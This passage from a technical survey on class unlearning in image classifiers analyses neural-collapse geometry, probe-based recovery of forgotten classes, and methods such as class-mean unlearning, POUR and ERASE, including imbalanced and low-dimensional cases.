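The main argument for the recognition standard is that it addresses the harm directly. The person in the face recognition example presumably cares about being recognised, whatever the technical cause. The main argument against it is that deleting data cannot meet it. Features that can tell strangers apart work on people outside the training set, and after retraining the deleted person is one more stranger. To make that person unrecognisable while other strangers stay recognisable, the system has to treat that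 person's pictures differently, so it must keep some way of detecting them, which is awkward for a privacy request.

Gao and colleagues also object to the compute needed to retrain a network for comparison. This objection is weak for small networks, since the ten reference networks in *Erased, but Not Gone* took less than one hour on a single GPU. The paper concedes that the compute may be prohibitive for foundation models.

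### Subtracting the retrained score

Anyone who accepts the influence standard can still use a probe if they also run it on a network retrained without the forgotten class. For its own recovery test, *Source-Free Class Relearning* subtracts the score of such a retrained network. The difference is excess recoverability, meaning recovery beyond what generally useful features make possible.

The two networks should differ only in how they came to lack the class. Using the same class for both is especially important because the probe's score for a single missing class had a standard deviation of 16.88 points among Gao and colleagues' retrained Tiny-ImageNet networks. Comparing one class with the average of others could therefore create or conceal a large excess.

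*Source-Free Class Relearning* found that the class was easy to recover after several unlearning methods, but that recovery exceeded the retrained reference for only some of them. It treats recovery above that reference as stronger evidence that earlier training on the class left a trace, but not as proof that the model memorised particular pictures.

After the same subtraction, Gao and colleagues' averages for CIFAR-10 with one class removed put SalUn and random labels about 15 points above the retrained network, and SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD projection below it. On Tiny-ImageNet with twenty classes removed, all seven methods score at least 24 points above the retrained network. The evidence for leftover influence is therefore much stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, even though the raw probe scores are lower there.

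On CIFAR-100 with one class removed, every method scores below the retrained network, but so does the original model, by ten points. These low scores are therefore not evidence of forgetting. The original model trained on the class, so its score includes that influence, and a probe that still places it below the retrained network cannot detect the influence in other models either. Subtracting the retrained network's score is informative only where the original model scores clearly above the retrained one.

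Relearning speed is another way to compare unlearned models with retrained networks. *Erased, but Not Gone* fine-tuned models on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until they recognised 90% of its test pictures. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs, and their accuracy on the retained classes fell to between 36% and 58%. Models unlearned with SSD took 25 to 35 epochs and kept about 80% accuracy on the retained classes. Models unlearned with POUR-D reached 90% in two of three runs, after 15 or 16 epochs, and kept about 77%. Both therefore relearned the class faster than the retrained networks and lost less accuracy on the retained classes.

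SCRUB reached the threshold in four or five epochs, but its accuracy on the retained classes fell to 0%, so the model had mostly learned to give every picture the same label. Amnesiac never reached the threshold in three runs, although its probe score was almost 30 points above the retrained network's. A class can evidently be easy for a probe to recognise from fixed features and still be hard to restore by fine-tuning on a few pictures.

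## What has to change before the features lose the class?

A probe can find a class whenever the features of its images occupy a separate region, so moving the whole class to another separate region does not hide it. The features lose the class only when those of its images mix with those of other classes. Researchers have tried to do this by tying the final layer to the class means during unlearning, by projecting out the direction of the class, and by moving its features onto those of retained classes.

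### Tying the final layer to the class means

Gao and colleagues combine existing unlearning methods with a class-mean features (CMF) classifier, the kind of final layer that Jiang and colleagues designed for ordinary training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the mean feature vector of every class, including the one to forget.
2. Subtract the global mean from each class mean and scale the result to length 1:
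$$w_k = \frac{\mu_k - \mu_G}{\lVert \mu_k - \mu_G \rVert}.$$
3. Use these vectors as the rows of the final layer, without biases, and freeze them.
4. Train the earlier layers for one epoch with the loss of the chosen unlearning method.
5. Rebuild the final layer from the new features, and repeat until the last epoch.

This rules out every final-layer edit described so far, because the classifier has no bias to lower and each rebuild resets both the direction and length of the forgotten class's row.

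Moving the class as a whole also stops working once the final layer is rebuilt. In the earlier example, the features of class 4 move from $\mu_4$ to $-\mu_4$, which is enough to make a fixed final layer misclassify them. The rebuilt row is $w_4 = -\mu_4$, so a class 4 picture has a logit of 1 for its own class and $-0.17$ for each of the others, and the network classifies it correctly again.

Besides mixing with other classes, there is one other way a final layer without biases can lose the forgotten class. If the class sits exactly at the centre of the retained ones, its centred mean is zero, so the layer's weights have no direction to align with and can't reliably pick it out. The nearest-class-mean rule still can, but on CIFAR-10 its accuracy on the forgotten classes stayed within five points of the final layer's for all the methods tested. The unlearned models therefore don't seem to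 have relied on centring the class in this way.

Each rebuild passes the whole dataset through the earlier layers once, which Gao and colleagues consider little computation compared with training. The owner must therefore still have labelled pictures of every class, both retained and forgotten, while unlearning runs.

### Does the class disappear from the features?

Gao and colleagues tested five methods with this final layer. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the forgotten classes, with the original and retrained networks for comparison.

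| Dataset, classes removed | Original | Retrained | Random labels | SalUn | NegGrad+ | SCRUB | UNSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 94.02% | 77.35% | 85.71% | 84.68% | 68.02% | 60.68% | 31.16% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 94.00% | 67.33% | 81.47% | 83.39% | 75.29% | 62.77% | 28.65% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 75.00% | 85.20% | 59.20% | 59.40% | 55.20% | 55.60% | 35.20% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 75.90% | 60.94% | 66.44% | 67.20% | 50.62% | 58.34% | 20.98% |
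| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | 60.80% | 46.40% | 32.80% | 41.20% | 41.20% | 36.80% | 26.80% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 | 66.08% | 30.36% | 36.58% | 46.14% | 53.82% | 54.28% | 23.02% |

The paper's results don't support its claim that these methods consistently bring probe accuracy well below that of the retrained network. Only 19 of the 30 scores are below the retrained network's, and five of those come from removing a single CIFAR-100 class, where even the original network scores below the retrained one. UNSIR is below in all six settings and SCRUB in five, but random labels and SalUn are below in only two each. When twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes are removed, UNSIR is the only method that scores below the retrained network.

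The tied layer did at least lower the probe's score in 28 of 30 cases, compared with the same methods using an ordinary final layer. Both exceptions were NegGrad+ on CIFAR-10, where the score rose by about one point.

An unknown part of this improvement comes from the training settings. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate was twenty times higher than in the ordinary version for random labels, and fifty times higher for SCRUB. UNSIR and NegGrad+ kept the same learning rate and number of epochs there, so comparing their two versions is fairer. With one class removed, UNSIR's probe score fell from 85.29% to 31.16%, while NegGrad+'s rose from 67.09% to 68.02%. So tying the final layer can have a very large effect, but it depends on the method.

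The geometry suggests why random labels gain so little. At the start of unlearning, a collapsed forget picture has nearly all its probability on class $f$, so the average push on its features, given earlier, reduces to

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq f} w_j - w_f = -\frac{K}{K-1}\,w_f.$$

This points through the centre to the opposite side, as in the four-class example above, and so no closer to one retained class than to another. The class moves as a block, so the classifier can identify it again after the next rebuild. UNSIR instead trains on noise images that damage the features, which may be why its forgotten class mixes with the others.

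Forget accuracy no longer drops to zero. With one CIFAR-10 class removed, the finished networks still recognised it 80.70% of the time after random labels, 78.07% after SalUn, 54.50% after NegGrad+, 33.78% after SCRUB and 12.91% after UNSIR. The lowest value in any setting was 9.16%. These results are failures by the usual measure, but forget accuracy is now a better guide to what the features retain. With SalUn, for example, the gap between the output and the probe shrank from about 93 points to about 7. An owner who needs zero forget accuracy can still delete the class's output unit afterwards.

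The loss in retain accuracy varies. On CIFAR-10, UNSIR with the tied layer had a retain accuracy of 91.79%, almost the same as without that layer. With one Tiny-ImageNet class removed, the five methods lost between 2.7 and 4.5 points relative to the original network's 65.27%.

### Projecting out the class direction

*POUR* starts from the collapsed geometry itself. If one direction represents each class, then removing that direction from every feature vector should remove the class. The method uses the weight row $w_f$ of the forgotten class and replaces the features $h$ by

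$$Ph, \qquad P = I - \frac{w_f w_f^\top}{\lVert w_f \rVert^2}.$$

The matrix $P$ deletes the component along $w_f$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. POUR-P, the simpler of the two versions, inserts this projection after the earlier layers and requires no training. If the owner doesn't have the weight row, they can use the average feature vector of the forget pictures instead.

The proof that the retained classes stay evenly spread is short. Suppose the class means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ form a simplex ETF with vectors of length 1, with $K \geq 3$ and $w_f$ pointing along $\mu_f$. Every other mean has a dot product of $-1/(K-1)$ with $\mu_f$, so the projection turns it into

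$$u_i = P\mu_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{K-1}\,\mu_f.$$

Its squared length is

$$\lVert u_i \rVert^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{(K-1)^2} = \frac{K(K-2)}{(K-1)^2},$$

which is the same for every retained class. For two different retained classes, the dot product is

$$u_i \cdot u_j = -\frac{1}{K-1} - \frac{1}{(K-1)^2} = -\frac{K}{(K-1)^2}.$$

Dividing this by the squared length gives a cosine of $-1/(K-2)$, the value for a simplex ETF of $K-1$ vectors. The $u_i$ also sum to zero, because the original means do and $P\mu_f = 0$. Scaling them to length 1 therefore gives a simplex ETF with one class fewer.

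In the four-class example, projecting out $\mu_4$ gives

$$u_1 = \tfrac{2}{3\sqrt3}(1,1,2), \quad u_2 = \tfrac{2}{3\sqrt3}(1,-2,-1), \quad u_3 = \tfrac{2}{3\sqrt3}(-2,1,-1).$$

After the projection, each retained class mean has length 0.94. The cosine between any two has gone from $-1/3$ to $-1/2$, and the angle from 109.5 to 120 degrees. The distance between them is still 1.63, because $\mu_i - \mu_j$ is perpendicular to $\mu_4$ and the projection leaves it unchanged. With only two classes the method would fail, since the means are opposite and the projection sends both to zero.

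### Alone at the origin

The projection sends the forgotten class to the origin, where the old final layer scores all the retained classes equally. *POUR* calls this complete forgetting. The theorem assumes that the features of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, and shows that the probabilities become uniform as the clouds shrink to points.

But no other class is at the origin, so a new linear classifier can pick this one out with a weight row of zeros and a suitable bias. A probe could do the same in the earlier example, where a class left out of training landed at the centre. The nearest-class-mean rule also identifies the class at the origin, without any training.

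Shrinking the clouds helps the new classifier, because an image is less likely to fall on the wrong side of the boundary. In the limit, a new final layer identifies the class perfectly, even though the old one has lost all trace of it. The projection does bring the forgotten class closer to the others. With ten classes, its distance to each retained mean falls by a third, from 1.49 to 0.99, so a probe should do somewhat worse on real features with some scatter.

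Consistent with this, POUR-P's probe score in *Erased, but Not Gone* was 83.38%, lower than the original network's but far above the retrained network's.

*Forgotten but Recognizable* found that after POUR-P removed one class from CIFAR-100, a probe still recognised 75.11% of its pictures. After POUR-P removed twenty classes, the probe recognised 77.89%. In theory, removing several classes should work better than removing one, because they would all land on the same spot. With twenty classes there, a probe could get at most 5% of their pictures right.

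Real features evidently distinguish the classes in other directions too, partly because the weights and class means are not perfectly aligned. In the standard SGD run of Zhao and colleagues, the overall cosine between them was about 0.94. At that cosine, projecting out the weight row leaves a component $\sqrt{1-0.94^2} = 0.34$ times as long as the class mean. Another reason is that the final layer does not use most of the 512 feature dimensions.

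In one contrary result, a linear probe on features from a frozen face recognition network recognised almost nothing after POUR-P. However, a detector trained to separate the forgotten faces from those of a retained person still succeeded. The argument about the origin shows that a suitable classifier exists, but a probe trained on all classes at once may not find it.

### Training the projection into the network

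POUR-P also leaves the earlier layers as they were, so anyone who can read the features before the projection gets the original ones. For this reason *POUR* adds a second version, POUR-D. It trains the earlier layers on the forget pictures so that their new features match the projected old ones:

$$\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - P h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2.$$

POUR-D needs no retained images. When it was used to remove one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, forget accuracy fell to 0.37% and retain accuracy fell from 94.47% to 92.86%. On CIFAR-100, retain accuracy fell further, from 77.69% to 73.44%.

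POUR-D's training target limits how much of the class it can erase. For each forget picture, the target $Ph_{\text{old}}(x)$ removes only one component of the old features, so the network learns to preserve whatever else identified the class. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, POUR-D's probe score of 70.24% is lower than POUR-P's but still well above the retrained network's.

The paper's comparison with a retrained network supports this. It uses centred kernel alignment to measure how similar each network's features for the forgotten class are to the retrained network's. On CIFAR-10, the original network scored 0.26 and POUR-D scored 0.31, the best result among methods that used only the forget set, but plain fine-tuning on retained pictures reached 0.63. On CIFAR-100, POUR-D scored 0.57, slightly below the original network's 0.60.

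### Moving the class onto retained classes

*Forgotten but Recognizable* avoids giving the forgotten class its own region of feature space. Its method, ERASE, is for a service that keeps its model private and sends customers only features. The model's weights don't change. When the model recognises a picture from a forgotten class, the service picks a retained class at random and edits the features to look like those of a typical picture from that class. It uses the same retained class each time the same picture is submitted.

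The edited features have to match the target class in both their mean and how they scatter around it. Suppose the features vary along a single direction, and the target class has a standard deviation of 1. If the moved pictures have the right mean but a standard deviation of only 0.2, a detector that flags everything within 0.37 of the mean will flag 93% of the moved pictures and only 29% of the real ones. No linear boundary could do this, because the two groups have the same mean, but a small neural network can learn it easily.

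The paper makes the requirement precise with a bound. Let $Q$ be the distribution of edited features from forgotten class $c$ that were sent to class $k$, let $P_k$ be the distribution of class $k$'s own features, and let $\pi$ be the share of class $c$ that goes to $k$. If all classes are equally common and the original final layer assigns each edited picture to its target, then the most accurate possible classifier recognises at most a fraction

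$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P_k)}{\pi - 1 - \log \pi}$$

of those pictures as class $c$. The numerator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over $Q$, where $q$ and $p$ are the densities of $Q$ and $P_k$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

A short derivation shows where the bound comes from. Among the features that the final layer assigns to class $k$, class $c$ has density $\pi q$ and class $k$ has density $p$. The most accurate classifier answers $c$ only where $\pi q \geq p$, so the ratio $t = p/q$ is at most $\pi$ there. Since $p$ integrates to at most 1 wherever $q$ is positive,

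$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P_k) = \int q\,(-\log t) \;\geq\; \int q\,(t - 1 - \log t).$$

The last bracket is never negative, and for $t$ below 1 it grows as $t$ falls. The bracket is therefore at least $\pi - 1 - \log\pi$ wherever the classifier predicts $c$. So the divergence is at least this number times the fraction of pictures for which the classifier predicts $c$, which is the bound.

Spreading a class over many targets tightens the bound. With one CIFAR-100 class removed, $\pi$ is $1/99$ and the denominator is 3.61, so a divergence of 0.1 limits recognition to 2.8%. With one CIFAR-10 class removed, $\pi$ is $1/9$ and the same divergence limits recognition to 7.6%. Near each target, real pictures outnumber the moved ones by 99 to 1 or 9 to 1, so a classifier that maximizes accuracy predicts the more common class. If all the pictures moved to a single target, $\pi$ would be 1 and the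 bound would not limit recognition at all.

For Gaussian features in one dimension, the divergence is

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2s^2} + \frac12\left(r^2 - 1 - \log r^2\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the means, $s$ is the target's standard deviation, and $r$ is the moved class's standard deviation divided by the target's. The first term measures the error in location and the second the error in shape. Small errors add up over many dimensions. If the scatter is 10% too narrow in each of 100 independent directions, the total divergence is 1.04, and the limit for one CIFAR-100 class rises to 29%.

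### Reading the means from the weights

To match a retained class, the service needs that class's mean and scatter, but it may no longer have the pictures. ERASE avoids needing them by using the alignment between weights and means. In a fully collapsed network, each centred class mean is the same multiple of its weight row. The service can measure this multiple on the forgotten class, whose pictures it still has, and apply it to the other rows. In the four-class example, $\mu_4$ and the rows of $W$ are enough to recover $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$ exactly.

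Real networks are only partly collapsed, so ERASE uses a more flexible rule. For a final layer fitted by squared error, the formula of Webb and Lowe implies

$$m_k = K\,\Sigma_T\, w_k,$$

where $\Sigma_T$ is the total covariance of the features. ERASE multiplies the scaled weight rows by $\Sigma_T^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The value 0 corresponds to full collapse and 1 to the squared-error formula. The service must have stored the overall mean and covariance before the deletion request, and it uses them to choose $\alpha$ and to locate the centre of the retained classes.

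The shape comes from the forgotten classes. ERASE averages their covariances, makes the result somewhat rounder, and assumes that every retained class scatters in the same way. The edit itself then has four steps:

1. Remove the component of the features that the final layer ignores. This doesn't change any logit.
2. Subtract the mean of the forgotten class, stretch or shrink the remainder so that its covariance matches the predicted one, and add the predicted mean of the target.
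3. Move the result along the target's weight row until the final layer assigns it to the target with high confidence.
4. Apply the first and third steps to retained pictures as well, so that they don't give away which features the service has edited.

The first step is essential because, without it, probes recovered the forgotten classes from the ignored directions. The second step uses optimal transport, here the map that produces the required covariance while moving the features as little as possible. This map is reversible for each forgotten class and target, so different pictures keep different features.

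A variant called ERASE-M stores the mean and covariance of every class in advance and uses these instead of predictions. For classes with enough training images, it stores a mixture of Gaussians.

### What the customer can still detect

The paper tested both versions in 21 classification settings, covering several networks and different numbers of forgotten classes. The table shows how often new classifiers recognised the forgotten classes, averaged over the settings.

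| Features | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.11% | 82.65% |
| Retrained | 78.44% | 80.94% |
| ERASE | 0.05% | 3.01% |
| ERASE-M | 0.04% | 0.09% |

Accuracy on the retained classes remained high. With one CIFAR-100 class removed, the linear probe correctly classified 78.57% of the retained pictures using ERASE's features and 77.62% using the features after POUR-P.

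A second set of tests measured how well a detector could tell whether a picture belonged to any forgotten class. Scores are the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector ranks a random picture from a forgotten class above a random one from a retained class, so 50% is guessing. With twenty CIFAR-100 classes removed, a detector reached 90.4% on ERASE's features and 50.4% on ERASE-M's. ERASE's predicted means and shapes hid which forgotten class a picture came from, but not that it came from one of them.

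This matters most when there is only one forgotten class, because detecting a forgotten picture then means recognising the class. With one CIFAR-100 class removed, the linear probe recognised 0.00% of its pictures from ERASE's features, yet a detector reached an AUC of 80.5%. The probe scored zero partly because of the 99-to-1 odds near each target. A customer looking for one particular person can offset those odds by training a classifier that gives that person's pictures more weight.

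In further tests, both location and shape mattered. When ERASE-M matched only the means, a linear detector averaged an AUC of 54.6%, but a neural network with two hidden layers reached 73.8%. With the shapes matched as well, the same kind of network reached only 54.1%. Another test sent the forgotten classes to one broad Gaussian cloud covering all the retained classes. A neural network detected these pictures with an AUC of 83.4%, presumably because many of them landed between classes, where real pictures are rare.

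The method also has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. Each edited picture imitates a randomly chosen retained class, so a deleted person's face produces the features of someone else in the system, and a customer's classifier will tend to name that other person. The service also has to keep recognising the deleted person to edit the right pictures, and the maps it uses for this come from that person's data. It can delete that person's pictures once it has computed the maps.

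The edit is meant to leave some information in the features. In the paper's tests on new tasks, such as telling apart people who were not among the original classes, the edited features kept most of the original accuracy. Replacing each edited picture's features with one fixed vector per target would also hide the forgotten class, but it performed much worse on these tasks.

### What each method needs and guarantees

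The methods differ most in what the owner must have when a deletion request arrives.

| Method | What the owner needs | Do the earlier layers change? | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean unlearning | Labelled pictures of all classes and a few epochs of training | Yes | No theorem about the resulting features |
| POUR-P | The class's weight row or its mean | No | Even spacing of retained classes and uniform outputs for the forgotten one, under full collapse |
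| POUR-D | Pictures of the forgotten class and some training | Yes | The same, if training reproduces the projected features |
| ERASE | Pictures of the forgotten class, plus the overall mean and covariance stored in advance | No | A limit on recognition, if the predicted means and shapes are accurate |
| ERASE-M | Statistics for every class, stored in advance | No | The same limit, and one on detectors, if the edited features match the target class |

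ERASE-M has the strongest results against new classifiers, but they hold only while the model stays private. With either ERASE-M or POUR-P, anyone who obtains the weights can compute the unedited features, just as anyone with the old final layer could undo the edit in the opening experiment. Class-mean unlearning and POUR-D change the earlier layers, so their networks can be shared without exposing the original features, though a probe can still identify much of the class in most of them.

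These methods also do little to help an owner who must remove the deleted data's influence. ERASE and ERASE-M leave every weight as it was after training on that data. Class-mean unlearning changes the weights but has no mechanism for stopping at the result retraining would give. With one CIFAR-10 class removed, the probe score was 46 points below the retrained network's with UNSIR and eight points above it with random labels.

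## What if collapse is partial or the classes are unbalanced?

Most of the algebra above assumes classes of equal size, enough feature dimensions, and features that sit exactly at their class means. Real tasks often break these assumptions. A face recognition system may have hundreds of photographs of one person and three of another, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Lowering the bias of the forgotten class still works, because the proof uses only the logits. The class-mean rule and edits that change the direction of a weight row do depend on the geometry.

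### Rare classes that merge

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, trained VGG and ResNet networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST in which some classes kept all their images and the others kept only a few. The imbalance ratio $R$ is the size of a common class divided by the size of a rare one. As $R$ grew, the weight rows of the rare classes turned towards each other, and beyond a finite value of $R$ they became nearly identical. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse and had predicted it from a model with free features of limited average length. The predicted threshold closely matched the one they later found in a VGG13 on CIFAR-10.

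A short calculation in the unconstrained features model gives a similar threshold. Suppose rare classes 3 and 4, with $n_B$ pictures each, share one weight row and one feature vector. Choose a direction $u$ that no row or feature uses. Move the two rows apart by $\pm\varepsilon u$ and the features of the two classes apart by $\pm\delta u$. Because the two classes had equal probabilities, the loss on each of their pictures falls by about $\varepsilon\delta$. The average loss over all $N$ pictures therefore falls by $2n_B\varepsilon\delta/N$, while the penalty rises by $\lambda_W\varepsilon^2 + n_B\lambda_H\delta^2$. With the best ratio of $\varepsilon$ to $\delta$, separating the classes pays only if

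$$\sqrt{n_B} > N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}.$$

In an example with ten classes, five have 5,000 pictures each and the other five are rare. With the penalties used earlier, $\lambda_W = 0.01$ and $\lambda_H = 0.00001$, the rare classes merge if they have 64 pictures or fewer each, an imbalance ratio of about 78 or more.

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, prove a sharp threshold of this kind. They also show that each class's features still shrink to a single point when classes differ in size, and that past the threshold the rare classes all share the same point. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) gives an exact threshold for non-negative features. Hong and Ling argue that the effect of imbalance fades as the dataset grows. In the inequality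 above, the effect fades only if the penalties also shrink, because at a fixed $R$ the right side grows faster than the left.

When rare classes merge, the network loses accuracy even before anyone edits it. It gives those classes equal probabilities on every picture, so it cannot reach zero training error. In one test, Fang and colleagues kept five or six pictures in each rare class and added pictures only to the common ones. Test accuracy on the rare classes got worse at $R = 1000$.

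Removing one of two merged classes can raise retain accuracy. Suppose classes 1 and 2 are common, the rare classes 3 and 4 have merged, and the final layer has no biases. Deleting the output unit of class 4 breaks the tie between classes 3 and 4, so the network now assigns every picture of class 3, and every forgotten picture of class 4, to class 3.

Projecting out the direction of $w_4$, as POUR does, is much worse. Class 3 has the same row as class 4 and its features lie along the same direction, so the projection sends both to zero and the network loses class 3 along with class 4. Even before the projection, a probe could not have told the two classes apart, at least on the training pictures.

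### Rare classes that stay separate

With weak weight decay, the rare classes don't merge, but the geometry still changes. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) derives the best solution in the limit of vanishing weight decay. After scaling, the correct logit on every training picture is $1 - 1/K$ and each wrong logit is $-1/K$, whatever the class sizes. The vectors that produce these logits differ from those in the balanced case.

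Suppose half the classes are common and half are rare, and write $s = \sqrt{(R+1)/2}$. For two rare classes, the published formulas simplify to

$$\cos(w_3, w_4) = \frac{s-2}{K-2+s}, \qquad \cos(\mu_3, \mu_4) = -\frac{2 - 1/s}{K-2+1/s}.$$

When $R = 1$, both equal $-1/(K-1)$, as in a simplex ETF. As $R$ grows, the rare rows move closer together while the rare means move further apart, so a row no longer points in the same direction as its own class mean.

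The balance condition still holds and helps to explain this. Its sum includes the features of every picture, so a common class counts $R$ times as much as a rare one. Common classes therefore have longer weight rows and shorter features. With four classes and $R = 100$, the weight rows have length 2.60 for common classes and 1.51 for rare ones, and the class means have lengths 0.29 and 0.73 respectively.

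An edit that changes only one bias, or only rescales or reverses one row, has the same effect on the training pictures as in the balanced case, because the logits are the same. Gradient ascent on the forget set is different because its first step subtracts a multiple of $\mu_4$ from $w_4$, and the effect on other classes depends on the angles between the means. The table shows the effect on four classes when this subtraction is just large enough to remove class 4. Before the edit, every correct logit leads by 1. The last two columns give the retained classes' remaining lead over class 4.

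| $R$ | Cosine of rare rows | Cosine of rare means | Cosine of rare row and its mean | Lead left, rare class 3 | Lead left, common classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.08 | −0.65 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.56 | −0.87 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

At $R = 100$, the edit barely affects the common classes but removes most of the other rare class's lead. If the subtraction were 16% larger than necessary, the network would assign pictures of class 3 to class 4, the class being forgotten. The effect is weaker with more classes. With ten classes and $R = 100$, a rare neighbour keeps a lead of 0.77, compared with 0.89 when the classes are balanced.

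Two versions of POUR's projection that are the same under full collapse also give different results when the classes are unbalanced. Projecting out the mean $\mu_4$ gives the forgotten pictures a logit of zero for all three retained classes and leaves the retained classes' leads over each other unchanged. Projecting out the row $w_4$ at $R = 100$ gives the forgotten pictures a logit of 0.34 for each common class and −0.67 for class 3, and cuts the common classes' lead over class 3 from 1 to 0.66. The mean is therefore the better choice for unbalanced classes, if the pictures needed to compute it are available.

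The class-mean rule still classifies every training picture correctly in this geometry, because each class has collapsed to its own point. Between a common and a rare class, its boundary and the learned layer's both pass through the midpoint of the two means, but at $R = 100$ they cross at an angle of 47 degrees. The two rules can therefore classify a test picture differently if it lies off the line through the means.

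Thrampoulidis and colleagues compared this geometry with a ResNet-18 and a VGG-13 trained on three image datasets with imbalance ratios up to 100. The weights and means were always closer to it than to a simplex ETF, but the match was worse at higher ratios and for the features than for the weights. The imperfect match is understandable, since with unequal classes no positive amount of weight decay produces the predicted geometry exactly.

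Full collapse may not be desirable for rare classes. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) shows, in a statistical model with limited data, that classes with fewer than a certain number of pictures have a lower expected error if their features keep some spread. Its training method lets common classes collapse and preserves spread in the rare ones. This unequal spread would make the class-mean rule less reliable, as in the earlier two-class example.

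### More classes than dimensions

A simplex ETF of $K$ classes needs $K-1$ feature dimensions, and no other equally spaced arrangement can get by with fewer. Suppose $K$ vectors of length 1 all have the same pairwise cosine $c$, which is below 1. If some combination $\sum_k a_k u_k$ is zero, its dot product with $u_j$ gives

$$a_j(1-c) + c\sum_k a_k = 0.$$

The second term is the same for every $j$, so all the $a_j$ must be equal. The vectors therefore have at most one linear relation among them, so they span at least $K-1$ dimensions. In fewer dimensions, some pairs must be closer than others.

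Jiang and colleagues describe an arrangement, which they call a softmax code, that replaces the simplex when all features and weight rows have length 1 and training makes the softmax very sharp. It maximizes the smallest distance from any weight row to the convex hull of the other rows, which is the smallest convex region that contains them.

In two dimensions, a softmax code spaces the classes evenly around a circle. With $K$ classes, the correct logit exceeds the largest wrong logit by $1 - \cos(2\pi/K)$, which is 1 for four classes, 0.29 for eight and 0.002 for a hundred. In three dimensions, four classes can form a tetrahedron, which raises the gap to $4/3$.

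The loss of margin is much smaller in high dimensions. Jiang and colleagues prove that the smallest distance is exactly 1 whenever $K$ is between $d+2$ and $2d$. A simplex ETF achieves $K/(K-1)$, which is barely more than 1 when there are hundreds of classes. A network with 512 features can therefore go from 513 to 1,024 classes with almost no loss of margin. Beyond that, the margin shrinks slowly. By their bounds, the number of dimensions needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. When they reduced the feature dimension of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, test accuracy also fell slowly and closely followed the best possible distance.

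Direction edits are less safe on a softmax code. One example is removing the class at 0 degrees when four classes lie on a circle at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and each weight row equals its class mean.

- Lowering its bias by more than 1 works as usual, but the forgotten pictures no longer tie between all the retained classes. They go to one of the two neighbours and never to the class opposite.
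- Reversing its row puts that row exactly on top of the opposite class's row, so the two classes tie on every picture. On the tetrahedron, the same edit left all the retained classes correct.
- Projecting out its direction sends the opposite class to the origin as well, and the final layer can no longer recognise it.

The choice of neighbours therefore matters. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with only two features on automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs, so the best arrangement was this square. Cats and dogs ended up next to each other in all five runs. When they fixed the final layer in advance with cats opposite dogs, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two arrangements. The model will thus tend to classify pictures of a forgotten class as classes that resemble it, which the symmetric simplex does not predict.

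The theory only partly supports the class-mean rule. Jiang and colleagues prove that weights align with class means in two dimensions and when $K \le d+1$. In general, alignment depends on a conjecture about how to place points on a sphere. A class with more room than it needs, called a rattler, may also fail to become tight. In their experiments, a ResNet-18 with 10 features produced tight classes and close alignment on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. But that network used fixed vector lengths, and networks trained with ordinary weight decay did not reach equal lengths and even spacing when there were many classes.

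### Test pictures

Even with balanced classes and plenty of dimensions, collapse describes only the training pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* distinguishes two versions of collapse on test pictures. Strong test collapse means that every new picture lands on the point for its correct class. That can't be true in general, because a network trained on ten pictures would then contain a perfect classifier. Weak test collapse requires only that every new picture lands on one of the $K$ points, possibly the wrong one. This is possible in principle, but Hui and colleagues observed neither version.

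Scatter in the training and test features can move in opposite directions. When researchers increased a ResNet-18's training set from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the test features clustered more tightly and the training features more loosely. The researchers acknowledge that part of this comes from stopping training at a finite time.

Because of this scatter, an edit that rotates a weight row can cause the model to misclassify retained test pictures near a boundary, as the reversed row did in the four-class example. The class-mean rule works under much weaker conditions than collapse, which is why it could match the learned layer's accuracy to within a point on Gao and colleagues' test pictures.

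Hui and colleagues also found a drawback of collapse. They trained a network to separate animals from objects, then fine-tuned it to recognise eight of the original CIFAR-10 classes. Checkpoints with more collapse on the first task did worse on the second. In the extreme case, where five kinds of animal all land on one point and five kinds of object on another, no classifier using those features can exceed 20% accuracy on the ten kinds.

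The same argument applies to unlearning, for example when an owner tries to erase the truck class by training the network to classify trucks as cars. If the test features of both classes then fell on a single point, no probe could separate them. But test features stay scattered, so some of the difference between cars and trucks can remain, and a probe can learn it.

A later paper, *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023), defends the link between collapse and good test performance. It argues that continuing to train after training error reaches zero keeps widening the margins between classes, and that wider margins lower a bound on test error. This is compatible with Hui and colleagues' measurements, because wide margins on training pictures can help the model classify new pictures without making their features collapse.

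Some networks show little collapse even on training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked within-class scatter while training a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds and of faces, and BERT-Base, a text transformer, on online comments and on sentence pairs. It found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps on any of the four datasets. The theory of collapse may therefore not describe a fine-tuned classifier at the point when it is put to use.

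### Language models

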